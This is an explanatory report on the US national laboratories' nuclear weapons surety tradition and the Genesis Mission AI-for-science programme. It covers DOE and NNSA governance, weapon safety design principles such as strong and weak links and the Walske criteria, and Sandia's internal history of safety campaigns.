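# Nuclear Weapons Surety and the AI-for-Science Mandate at the US National Laboratories

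## What are the national laboratories, and what two jobs are they being asked to do?

The national laboratories of the US Department of Energy are 17 research institutions that work on physics, chemistry, computing and energy. Three of them also design nuclear weapons, and engineers there follow a tradition called surety, which aims to make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation all but impossible. Since November 2025 all 17 laboratories have also been under orders to speed up American science with artificial intelligence. On 10 July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), an independent federal body that advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites, told Congress that the department was denying it access to information and that its access problems were the most significant in the board's history. On 22 July the Department of Energy (2026) held the first summit of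 the Genesis Mission, its AI-for-science programme, and announced that partners had committed more than $800 million in support.

A growing number of AI companies and researchers work with these laboratories. They may deal with a laboratory in its role of keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure or in its role of speeding up scientific discovery, depending partly on which laboratory it is and who directs it.

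### Seventeen laboratories, two chains of command

As of 20 November 2025, the Department of Energy had three under secretaries below the Secretary and deputy secretary, one each for energy, science and nuclear security (Department of Energy, 2025). The Under Secretary for Nuclear Security also heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme. Congress set up NNSA in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency, partly because of concerns about security in the weapons complex. The law limits what the Secretary and other department officials may do in NNSA's affairs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024).

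The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, which consists of a primary, a secondary and the case around both. In the primary, conventional explosive surrounds a hollow plutonium core called a pit. Sandia designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and fits the weapon to the missile or aircraft that carries it.

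| Weapons laboratory | Founded | Main part in the weapons programme | Contractor | Weapons staff, fiscal year 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos (New Mexico) | 1943 | Nuclear design of the B61, W76 and W88; plutonium pits | Triad National Security (Battelle, Texas A&M, University of California) | 11,280 |
| Sandia (New Mexico and California) | 1949 | Non-nuclear components; integration of the whole weapon | A subsidiary of Honeywell | 14,140 |
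| Lawrence Livermore (California) | 1952 | Nuclear design of the W80, W87 and B83 | Lawrence Livermore National Security (Bechtel, University of California, Battelle and others) | about 7,700 |

The science side is larger and more loosely organized. The Under Secretary for Science oversees 13 of the 17 laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Leadership* page. That branch includes the Office of Science, the largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences, which oversaw ten laboratories as of the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Accounts of the department sometimes give ten and sometimes 13, depending on which office they mean. The branch's 13 and NNSA's three make 16, so one laboratory reports to neither.

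The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, cuts across this arrangement. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, to lead it. The mission aims to make American research and engineering twice as productive and influential within ten years, using all 17 laboratories and their roughly 40,000 staff, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The consortium behind it also includes five of NNSA's plants and sites. Weapons designers at Los Alamos therefore answer to NNSA for their warheads and also take part in an AI programme whose director is outside NNSA's chain of command. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, welcomed the mission on launch day as a way to strengthen the deterrent. The two jobs overlap, at least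 on paper, because one of the mission's declared purposes is to use AI to help keep the stockpile safe and reliable.

### Who actually runs the sites

Federal employees operate only one of the 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, as its director Brian Anderson explained in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*. At the other 16, the government owns the site and hires a company, a university or a consortium to run it under a management and operating contract. GAO, the audit office of Congress, traces this kind of contract to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Six Department of Energy offices use these contracts, and the government spent almost $193 billion on them between fiscal years 2006 and 2016.

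A physicist at Los Alamos thus works for Triad, and the department directs that physicist mostly through Triad's contract. The department's internal orders and policies, called DOE directives, bind a laboratory once the department has written them into the contract. The department can change how a laboratory works without any new law by rewriting a directive or letting a contractor drop one.

The arrangement also leaves few federal staff to oversee a great deal of work. The Congressional Research Service put NNSA's federal staff at about 2,000, a number that Congress caps, against more than 57,000 people across the weapons complex. NNSA keeps field offices, mostly next to the sites they supervise, but with so few federal staff, much depends on contractors checking their own work. Federal staffing is not growing with the workload either. For fiscal year 2027, NNSA asked for 29 per cent more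 money overall and for 1,992 federal staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Two years earlier it had asked for 2,084.

Complaints about the model run in both directions. In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress and led by Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies described relations between NNSA and its contractors as dysfunctional. The panel thought the government checked too many small transactions and had created an aversion to risk, which pushed the laboratories toward delay and excessive caution. A follow-up study by the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration found some improvement by 2020. The department's current wish to lighten the rules on its contractors therefore has a history that predates the Genesis Mission by about a decade, and AI does not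 fully explain it.

### Surety, stewardship and the safety basis

Official definitions of surety differ slightly. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, defines it as keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Safety covers accidents, errors and acts of nature, security covers theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, and control means that only an order from the President can lead to use. The handbook summarises this as an always/never requirement: a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2008 fact sheet from Sandia, lists safety, security and reliability instead.

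The discrepancy matters for any comparison with AI. Reliability is the probability that the weapon works as its designers and the military intend, while safety concerns how it fails. The handbook explicitly distinguishes the two. An organisation can be very good at making a product perform and have little skill at making it fail harmlessly. The Defense Department's definition keeps reliability and safety separate, so it is more useful for asking whether weapons laboratories have something to teach about AI. The two departments share the work of surety. The military has custody of a warhead for most of its life, while NNSA is responsible for its design, production, assembly, surety technology and eventual dismantlement, so surety work at the laboratories is mainly a matter of design.

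Stockpile stewardship is the programme that keeps existing warheads reliable without exploding any. The United States had conducted 1,054 explosive nuclear tests when Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, at first for nine months. The Clinton administration extended it the following year. Since then the laboratories have had to judge ageing weapons by taking them apart and refurbishing them, simulating them on very large computers, and running subcritical experiments, in which high explosive compresses plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had run 34 subcritical experiments underground in Nevada by 2024. People in Washington have periodically argued about whether stewardship is enough to sustain confidence in the weapons, and members of Congress were again questioning NNSA officials about testing policy in the spring of 2026. Of the weapons laboratories' older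 work, stewardship is the most natural fit for AI because it already consists largely of simulation, measurement and inference about weapons that the laboratories are not allowed to detonate.

Before a contractor runs a hazardous nuclear facility, such as a plutonium workshop or a bay where technicians take warheads apart, it must analyse what could go wrong in the building or its operations, and commit to specific controls. The approved analysis and the controls form the facility's safety basis, which a federal regulation requires (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 830, Subpart B). NNSA has approved permanent exemptions from this requirement for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. In June 2026 it refused to show the safety board the technical reviews behind those approvals.

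### "The labs" are not one institution

Fourteen of the 17 laboratories do not design weapons and never had the surety tradition. The accelerator physicists and battery chemists who work there have had no reason to learn the always/never requirement.

The other fourteen laboratories are not entirely separate from weapons work. NNSA's budget documents for fiscal year 2025 list nine of them, including Argonne, Oak Ridge, Idaho and Lawrence Berkeley, as doing some work for its weapons account. Savannah River's laboratory supports the processing of tritium, a short-lived form of hydrogen that modern warheads need. Several of the fourteen handle nuclear material and know a good deal about facility hazards. But doing research for the weapons programme is very different from being responsible for a warhead's design, and it is weak evidence that Argonne shares Sandia's habits.

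The laboratories also play different parts in the AI programme. At the July summit, Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge described months of work on a single sign-on for the Genesis platform, while Johney Green, the director of Savannah River, said his laboratory had concentrated more on the scientific challenges. Jens Dilling, who directs the Thomas Jefferson accelerator laboratory, saw the platform working for the first time that day, although his staff had built components of it, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). So when a company or an official announces a partnership with "the national laboratories" and mentions their long record with nuclear weapons, readers need to know which laboratory has signed.

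### What would count as evidence

Among the laboratories' partners, this matters most to AI safety researchers, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, study how to make models behave as intended, or build safeguards. They use "safety" differently from weapon designers, for whom it concerns detonation, and facility managers, for whom it concerns workers and neighbours. A laboratory could have an excellent record in one kind of safety and a poor one in another, so evidence about how it handles plutonium does not automatically apply to how it tests a chatbot.

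The rules partly determine whether the custodian or the accelerator prevails in such partnerships, and they are changing. In August 2026 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. The department describes this as a shift from procedural compliance to accountability for results. In a letter of 20 November posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to find out whether the changes had weakened safety protections and how much contractors had influenced them. Written rules are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't always reflect what people do, because people sometimes ignore strict rules and sometimes keep careful habits after a rule is gone.

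Budget requests suggest that the weapons mission is in no danger of losing its funding to the scientific one. For fiscal year 2027, NNSA requested $32.80 billion, including $27.44 billion for weapons activities, while the Department of Energy requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, a cut of 13.5 per cent. The House Appropriations Committee has already offered NNSA much less than it asked for ($27.07 billion), though that would still be more than in 2026. It is hard to judge surety from these totals, since a weapons budget can pay for faster production as easily as for safer designs. The work for which contractors earn their fees may matter more than the total.

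The law that created the safety board requires the Secretary to give it prompt and unfettered access, and the board says the department did so for most of three decades. In the first half of 2026, the department explicitly refused eight requests. The dispute was still open in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) wrote *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* about the Nevada site. The board oversees defence nuclear facilities, not AI models, so this is indirect evidence about AI work, but it shows how the department currently treats an outsider with a legal right to inspect, which AI safety researchers don't have.

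The most direct test is what partners received. The $800 million announced in July is what outside organisations promised to contribute: computing time and credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. A count of what they received in return would have to separate access to scientific data and supercomputers, which serves the accelerating job, from test results, safeguards and expert judgement about dangerous capabilities, which serve the protective one.

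## How is a nuclear weapon designed to work always on command and never otherwise?

The always/never requirement is hard to meet because its two halves conflict. Any part that engineers add to prevent an accidental detonation can also fail in wartime and leave the weapon a dud. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers proposed a switch for missile warheads that would close only under conditions found in flight, such as the acceleration of a launch. The Army objected that another switch would make the warhead less reliable, as the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Air Force officers took offence at Sandia's nickname for the devices, "goofproofers", and replied that the Air Force had no goof-offs, according to a Sandia history that the National Security Archive (2022) published.

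For roughly the first decade of nuclear weapons, the conflict between "always" and "never" was mild. Crews kept the nuclear core, called a capsule, apart from the bomb and usually inserted it during the flight to the target. Without its capsule, a bomb could burn or its conventional explosive could go off, but it could not produce a nuclear explosion. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes three drawbacks of this arrangement: it exposed workers to more radiation, it required someone to handle the capsule in mid-air, and it could not work in a ballistic missile. From 1957 the laboratories moved to sealed pits, with the nuclear material built into the weapon at the factory. A sealed-pit weapon is ready at once, but it always contains everything needed for a nuclear explosion, so preventing an unintended one came to depend on switches.

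Officials disagreed about how much to worry about an accidental detonation. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk a "negligible factor". A year later, Sandia and the other two weapons laboratories described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because a weapon had to be ready to be useful. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes both documents.

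### The accidents of the 1960s

The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none produced even a partial nuclear explosion. The closest call on record came on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. The aircraft was on airborne alert, a programme that kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out.

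*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a Sandia review of what happened to the first bomb. The crew could pull its arming pin from the cockpit with a cord, but the twisting bomb bay pulled the pin out instead. A generator then supplied power as the bomb fell clear. Pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. Only the ready/safe switch, which the crew operated from the cockpit and had left on "safe", still blocked that signal.

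The second bomb's parachute never opened, so its timer did not start the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its ready/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts inside, as the National Security Archive explains. A hard enough blow could evidently arm the same kind of switch that had saved the first bomb. (Official accounts conflict on whether the second bomb's conventional explosive went off. The Sandia review says that it did, while the Pentagon's published summary records no explosion.)

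Sandia's engineers said in an internal film that the accident could be taken to show either that the bomb worked exactly as designed or that every switch but one had operated. The history of that one switch, a ready/safe switch, favours the second reading. Many ready/safe switches had a small motor that ran on 28-volt power from the aircraft, so a short circuit could arm the weapon. A crew member could also arm it by bumping the control or playing with it out of boredom. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that 25 ready/safe switches operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error. The speaker in the film says "some 30-some". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe.

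On 8 December 1964, at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway, partly because of the jet blast from the aircraft ahead, hit a concrete electrical box and caught fire. Parts of the five nuclear weapons on board burned. The weapons had gone from extreme cold to intense heat, which Wolfgang says their designers had not anticipated. Donnell draws the general lesson that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in a single accident, possibly in the worst order.

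Two accidents that scattered radioactive material changed policy the most. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off on impact, and clean-up crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The Pentagon ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

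### The Walske criteria

The Pentagon also wanted a numerical safety standard for weapon design. An earlier Defense Department study had assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It set the maximum acceptable probability at one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s several methods of calculation were in use, and Weaver describes confusion over whether a given probability applied to one weapon or to all of them, whether it covered a year or a lifetime, and whether it already included the chance of an accident occurring.

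Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set numerical safety limits in a letter of 14 March 1968 to the Atomic Energy Commission, the forerunner of the Department of Energy. They limit the probability that component malfunctions will cause a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon has received the signal that prepares it for arming. For normal storage and operation, the limit is one in a billion per weapon lifetime. For abnormal environments, such as a fire or a lightning strike, it is one in a million per exposure or accident. A weapon should stay fully reliable in a normal environment. In an abnormal one, it must stay safe but is not expected to work afterwards.

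Walske added a requirement called one-point safety. In a crash or fire the conventional explosive around the pit is most likely to go off from a single spot, and in that case the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The accident limit caps the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident has happened. If accidents had continued at the old rate of about one a year, each involving one weapon that just met the limit, the average wait for an accidental nuclear explosion would have been about a million years. The limit for normal conditions is stricter because every weapon spends its whole life in them. If each weapon has a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding, the chance that any weapon in an arsenal of 10,000 will explode is one in 100,000.

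These limits are still in force. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, repeats all three for new and refurbished weapons, with slightly updated wording.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

In 1968, no weapon in the stockpile had been proven to meet Walske's limits. Sandia set up a safety group that year, and its engineers began testing how safety hardware behaved in fires and crashes. Their predecessors had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. They had built elaborate fault trees and computer models on those assumptions. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) concede in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that the assumptions had no technical basis. In the tests, circuit boards melted and made new connections,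 wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact, and impacts forced switches shut. The group kept the charred parts in a "burned board room" to show visiting officials.

Within two years the group had a new approach, which became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. Its engineers set out to make a small part of the weapon behave predictably in any accident, rather than keep trying to predict every accident. The approach has three principles.

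*Isolation* means keeping energy away from the parts needed for detonation. Designers seal those parts behind a barrier that blocks electricity from lightning, power lines or the weapon's own batteries. "A perfect barrier will make a weapon perfectly safe", Plummer and Greenwood write, but it would also make the weapon useless. The barrier therefore needs a gate, called the strong link, which opens only when it receives the right signal and is built to stay shut through shock, fire and high voltage.

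*Incompatibility* means that the gate opens only to a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. At Goldsboro the ready/safe switch needed only 28 volts, which an aircraft full of broken wires is likely to supply. The other devices responded to falling, and a bomb falls the same way whether someone drops it on purpose or the aircraft breaks up. A strong link opens only to a unique signal, a long pattern of two kinds of pulse chosen because no natural source is likely to produce it. The pattern often has 24 steps, so if an accident generated 24 pulses at random, the chance of a match would be about one in 17 million. Because accidents don't produce neatly random pulses, engineers also check each pattern against the signals that an accident could plausibly create. Most strong links allow a single attempt, and a wrong pulse locks them shut.

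Modern weapons usually have two strong links with different patterns. One responds to human intent, and its pattern is not stored in the weapon, so a person has to supply it. According to the Department of Defense, the other responds to the weapon's trajectory, such as the path of a missile out of the atmosphere and back. Neither link can distinguish an authorised person from an unauthorised one, so the weapons also depend on use control, which includes guards, procedures and coded locks called permissive action links.

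*Inoperability* deals with accidents that no barrier can survive, such as a fire that burns long enough to soften steel. Designers therefore choose at least one part that the weapon needs to work, called the weak link, and build it to fail early and permanently in such an accident. The weak link is often a capacitor that stores the electrical energy for the detonators and is made of materials with a low melting point.

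### What happens in a fire

Suppose that a truck carrying a warhead crashes, brings down a power line and catches fire. Wolfgang uses a similar case and assumes that the crash has already disabled the warhead's ordinary internal safety switch. At first the weak link is still intact, so the weapon could in principle function, and only the two strong links keep the power line's electricity away from the firing circuit.

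In an example from the slides for Donnell's talk, as the parts heat up, the weak link (the capacitor) fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and the strong link fails at 1,100°F (about 590°C). The strong link blocks the electricity until it fails. Above 1,100°F, electricity may get through, but the weapon stays safe because the capacitor has already failed and can't store the energy needed to fire the detonators.

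If the gate failed before the capacitor, a live power line lying across the wreck could still charge the capacitor. The design has to ensure that the capacitor fails first. Wolfgang calls this the "thermal race" and compares it to asking whether an ice cream bar or a steel combination lock will melt first.

Even with a gap of 800°F, the strong link can reach its limit before the capacitor if the two sit some distance apart, because fires heat things unevenly. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the two parts were not always close together in the first generation of these devices, and that a local hot spot could compromise the strong link before the capacitor failed. Designers therefore prefer to put the parts side by side. Livermore went further by making the weak link a small explosive pellet that the strong link itself moves out of line with the main charge. The Sandia paper *Probability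 of loss of assured safety in temperature dependent systems* (Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, 2006) derives formulas for the chance that the weak links do not disable the system before the strong links fail.

### The arithmetic of independence

A single barrier that fails only once in a million accidents is extremely hard to build and almost impossible to verify. Designers instead place two barriers in series, each with a failure probability of at most one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

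1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A third barrier of the same quality lowers the probability to one in a billion. The designs match Walske's two limits because designers count on all three barriers in normal conditions, but only on the two strong links, and not the ordinary switch, in an accident.

Multiplying the two chances of failure gives too low a figure if one cause can defeat both barriers, such as a bad batch of metal or a blow that reaches both. Suppose that a tenth of each barrier's 1-in-1,000 chance of failure comes from shared causes. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.1 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The chance that both barriers fail separately is (0.9/1,000)², less than one in a million, and hardly affects the total. The pair is therefore about 100 times more likely to fail than the simple multiplication suggests.

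| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 per cent | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | about 1 in 9,900 |

A third barrier would not help much if the same cause could defeat it too. Even to stay within a factor of two of the target, no more than about one failure in 1,000 can have a shared cause. The evidence that the barriers fail independently must therefore be about as strong as the evidence that each one works. It is also harder to get, because engineers can test a single barrier but have to imagine how two might fail together.

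Designers try to achieve independence by using two different types of mechanism as well as two signals. Ideally, each strong link also has its own weak link and energy path, but Plummer and Greenwood admit that this "is not always done", because space is limited and not every weak link is acceptable. Weaver adds that true independence gets harder to achieve as a system grows more complex.

### Why designers prefer metal to rules and software

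A capacitor that melts at a known temperature needs no power supply or human intervention. Engineers call such a feature passive, and they trust it because its behaviour depends on material properties, which are the same at an accident site as in a laboratory. Strong links have moving parts, but they are mechanical for a similar reason. In Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, Sandia manager Marcus Craig says that mechanical parts are highly predictable in an accident. Strong links are still complex. The electrical one that Craig's group designed has 250 pieces, which technicians assemble by hand, sometimes under a microscope.

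Procedures have a poorer record. According to Weaver, two things held back weapon safety in the early decades: fear of losing reliability, and overconfidence in careful design and strict adherence to procedures. Under the procedure at Goldsboro, a crew member would pull the arming pin, but the accident pulled it instead. Some of the 25 inadvertent switch operations were also human errors, by people who presumably knew the rules. Software needs power and an intact circuit board, and Sandia's burned boards are good evidence against counting on either in a fire.

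The Department of Energy applies the same ranking to work on nuclear explosives, such as assembly and dismantlement. Contractors must eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise they should use engineered features, preferably passive rather than active ones, and use administrative rules where engineering cannot control the hazard. Each credible route to a nuclear detonation needs at least two independent measures to interrupt it. The Under Secretary for Nuclear Security must personally approve any operation that lacks the second.

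### How can anyone claim one in a million?

Neither the accident record nor direct testing can support the one-in-a-million claim. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion rule out only a probability above about 9 per cent per accident, and some of those accidents involved bombs without their capsules. By the same statistics, demonstrating one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Wolfgang's lower estimate of tens or hundreds of thousands of parts is still far more than the plants would ever produce for the weapons.

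Donnell states that it is impossible to "test-in" safety. Realistic accident tests destroy the hardware, cost too much and need facilities that don't exist, and no number of them would cover every possible accident. The laboratories instead build the case for safety from smaller claims. They start from a physical property, such as a melting point, and use computers to model how heat, force and electricity would travel through the weapon. They then calibrate the models with tests on components, subsystems and whole systems. Because the finished weapon is so hard to check, the laboratories mark each safety-critical feature for tighter control of design changes, materials and manufacture, and they test sample weapons from the stockpile throughout its life.

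Testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a barrier's failure rate is even as low as one in 1,000. The Kansas City plant built its 1,000th strong link for the W76-1 warhead only in 2013, seven years after production began. Failure estimates for single barriers must therefore depend partly on physics and engineering judgement.

Someone needs to challenge this kind of judgement. Under Sandia's rules, the designers alone must prove that a design is safe, and reviewers inside and outside the laboratory challenge the proof. One review group has its own funding and management. According to Plummer and Greenwood, it lists where the design departs from the principles rather than grading the weapon as acceptable or unacceptable.

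### What Sandia's own authors concede

Those reviews always find some shortcoming. Donnell writes that some aspects of a design "can never live up to the perfection implied by 'assured safety'", the laboratory's term for a weapon that stays safe in any accident, foreseen or not. His slides end with open questions, including whether "Black Swans" are lurking in the environments that designers think they understand. In 2011, designers had to evaluate the possibility of an accident setting off the conventional explosive at several points at once, but there was still no design requirement for it. The Department of Energy's 2026 order lists protection against such an accident as a subject for research.

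The "always" requirement also limits which safety features designers can add. Insensitive high explosive, which is very unlikely to detonate in a fire or crash, is heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind, so some warheads don't use it. The Department of Defense acknowledges that safety features involve trade-offs with performance and that not every warhead has all of them, but it maintains that every warhead meets the criteria.

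William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for some 30 years, wrote in 2001 that the risks of an unintentional detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". That the risks cannot be known is the more serious admission, because it applies to the one-in-a-million figure itself. Weaver notes that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s believed their designs were safe too, until accidents and tests proved otherwise. Weaver also worries about lost knowledge. The laboratories designed no new weapons from the early 1990s until work began on the W76-1, and the engineers who took on that warhead had to find out why their predecessors had made their choices. By then the principles were more than 30 years old, and the laboratories and the military had taken decades to apply them to the stockpile.

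## Did the laboratories live up to the surety tradition?

Sandia had developed Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety by 1972, and weapons that used it began to enter the stockpile in 1977. The military was still retiring weapons that lacked it in 1995, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* by the disarmament campaigner Greg Mello (1995). Engineering difficulty explains only part of the delay. Some people, including senior managers at Sandia, thought refitting old bombs was unnecessary, embarrassing or a waste of good engineers.

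The most detailed account is *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), where S2C stands for safety, security and control. Stevens ran Sandia's weapon safety department from 1968, so this is one side's history. The public version omits the outcomes of some disputes because they are classified, but it includes a good deal that embarrasses Sandia.

### Separate groups, separate opponents

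Surety at Sandia began as several small groups that managers set up at different times. A reliability group came first, in 1951, and a group studying the safety of whole weapon systems followed in 1960. Use control became a major effort in 1963 and included a team that tried to defeat its colleagues' locks. By 1965 the technology was ready but had no customer, so Sandia shelved it and disbanded the development team. Security came last. Stevens dates Sandia's serious involvement to the early 1970s, when engineers began to build protected trailers for moving warheads, and writes that security developed "essentially independently" of detonation safety.

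Sandia deliberately kept safety and use control separate. When Livermore proposed a mechanical device that would have served both, the Sandia manager Jack Howard wrote to the physicist Edward Teller in 1967, urging careful thought before anyone combined them.

Most of the resistance to use control came from the armed forces. In 1968 the Livermore physicist Marv Gustavson could not get clearance to join a government committee's tour of nuclear sites in Europe. People openly attributed this to his campaigning for better locks.

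Safety also had opponents within Sandia. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its Livermore branch, wrote a memorandum called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out that Sandia had far more people assessing reliability than safety. Managers recalled the memorandum and kept a single copy on file. Brumleve wrote a longer version, which the department manager, Bob Peurifoy, declined to approve for publication. Howard circulated it to selected reviewers anyway. In February 1968 Howard called directors and managers together for what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety. Brumleve was the only ordinary staff member present. The safety department opened that July. Stevens defends the recall, arguing that managers acted on the complaint, but concedes that others could call it suppression.

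Dissent fared better where the rules provided for it. Since 1960, the joint military and civilian groups that review each weapon system have had to include minority opinions in their reports. In 1970 Dick Shay, the Atomic Energy Commission's member of one such group, argued that a knowledgeable crew member could get through the metal shields around a Polaris missile's launch circuits. Two other members agreed at first but then withdrew their support. Shay persisted and showed how easily someone could cut through the shields. The Navy eventually had to make changes that cost millions of dollars, and the commission's successor agency rewarded Shay with a pay rise.

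### Peurifoy's campaign

Peurifoy, who had blocked Brumleve's report, became the best-known advocate of safer weapons. After his promotion to director of weapon development in September 1973, he reviewed the stockpile in light of Sandia's fire tests and concluded that bombs carried by aircraft were the urgent problem. Some were on aircraft that crews kept ready to take off at short notice. He proposed refitting four older types with strong links and weak links.

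A colleague presented the plan to Sandia's top managers on 1 February 1974. Stevens describes reactions ranging from indifference to direct opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued successfully against a refit, saying that it would imply Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on challenging research.

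Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, then put the case in a letter of 15 November 1974 to the general who ran the weapons programme in Washington. Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven weapon types over the next decade and replacing four more. Until then, he proposed that aircraft stand alert with these weapons only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Some people in the Pentagon called it the "Halloween letter" because it allegedly shocked Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy. Cotter, who had previously worked at Sandia, was the manager who had recalled Brumleve's memorandum. When he and the general came to see the charred hardware, both reportedly became angry.

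The government mostly responded with studies. A joint review in 1975 and 1976 covered the whole stockpile. Sandia then drew up a timetable for refits and retirements, and in March 1979 the Pentagon endorsed the timetable's goal in principle. The Pentagon accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended excluding 17. Only three hardware refits went ahead, although early retirements and changes in deployment achieved some of the other aims.

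Livermore was another obstacle. Its staff blamed Sandia's safety system for the high cost of the B77, a bomb the government cancelled in 1977. Later reviews attributed the cost instead to the number of new technologies in the design. Livermore later developed a rival safety device and by 1981 was trying to replace Sandia's remaining strong link in one warhead. No agreement between the agencies settled which laboratory was responsible for designing safety features, and Stevens warns readers not to take any current arrangement for granted.

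### The Drell panel and the case that weapons were safe enough

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to examine weapon safety. The panel found, from newly available and more detailed computer calculations, that some warheads had a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than officials had believed. By its count, only a little over half of the stockpile would have Sandia's safety system by the start of 1991. Most weapons also lacked the best protection against scattering plutonium: insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits, which have a heat-resistant shell around the plutonium. The panel also worried about the Navy's Trident II missile, because its W88 warheads contained conventional high explosive and sat in a ring around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate.

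The panel's report largely vindicated the Fowler letter 16 years later. Much of the remedy then came from outside the laboratories. President George H. W. Bush took the strategic bombers off alert in September 1991, and arms reductions sped up the retirement of older weapons.

Mello argued in 1995 that these changes had essentially solved the safety problem, and that the laboratories kept raising it for their own benefit. The end of the Cold War had taken away their main job, designing new weapons, and "safety" could justify new facilities and perhaps new designs. Mello wrote that the "real purpose" of the drive for ever safer weapons was to make "jobs and funding, and not the public, safe". Several of the proposed facilities were unrelated to safety. The National Ignition Facility, a laser with a lifetime cost of about $4.5 billion, would simulate the secondary stage of a weapon, which contains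 neither plutonium nor high explosive and had never had a known safety problem.

The armed services did not seem to want much more safety either. They had put a cruise missile warhead with a fire-resistant pit into storage and kept one without such a pit in service. Senior Pentagon officials judged that insensitive explosive for the W88 was not worth its cost of more than $3 billion. The Navy had instead stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with the warheads already attached, and Drell said this removed the worry about a dockside explosion. Mello cites an estimate that changing a warhead's explosive would take about six nuclear tests, which would make it harder to discourage other countries from testing.

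Peurifoy came to agree with part of this. In a paper written after the panel reported, Drell and Peurifoy advised against modifying tested nuclear explosives if a test ban was coming, even to make them safer. This was consistent with the earlier campaign, since Sandia could refit a weapon's electrical system without a nuclear test. Stevens, too, lists "No Premium for 'Safer'" among Sandia's principles, meaning that a design should earn no credit for exceeding the agreed threshold.

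Mello's case is strong for 1995, but it does not justify opposing refits in 1974, when bombers were on alert carrying weapons that Sandia's own engineers no longer trusted in a fire. It also relies heavily on official assurances that the stockpile was safe, which are weak evidence given what the Drell panel had just found. But Mello may well be right about the laboratories' motives. Sandia's managers turned down refits in 1974, when refits competed with new weapons for money and engineers, whereas the laboratories were enthusiastic about safety twenty years later, when they had no new weapons to design.

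### Can an organisation be this reliable?

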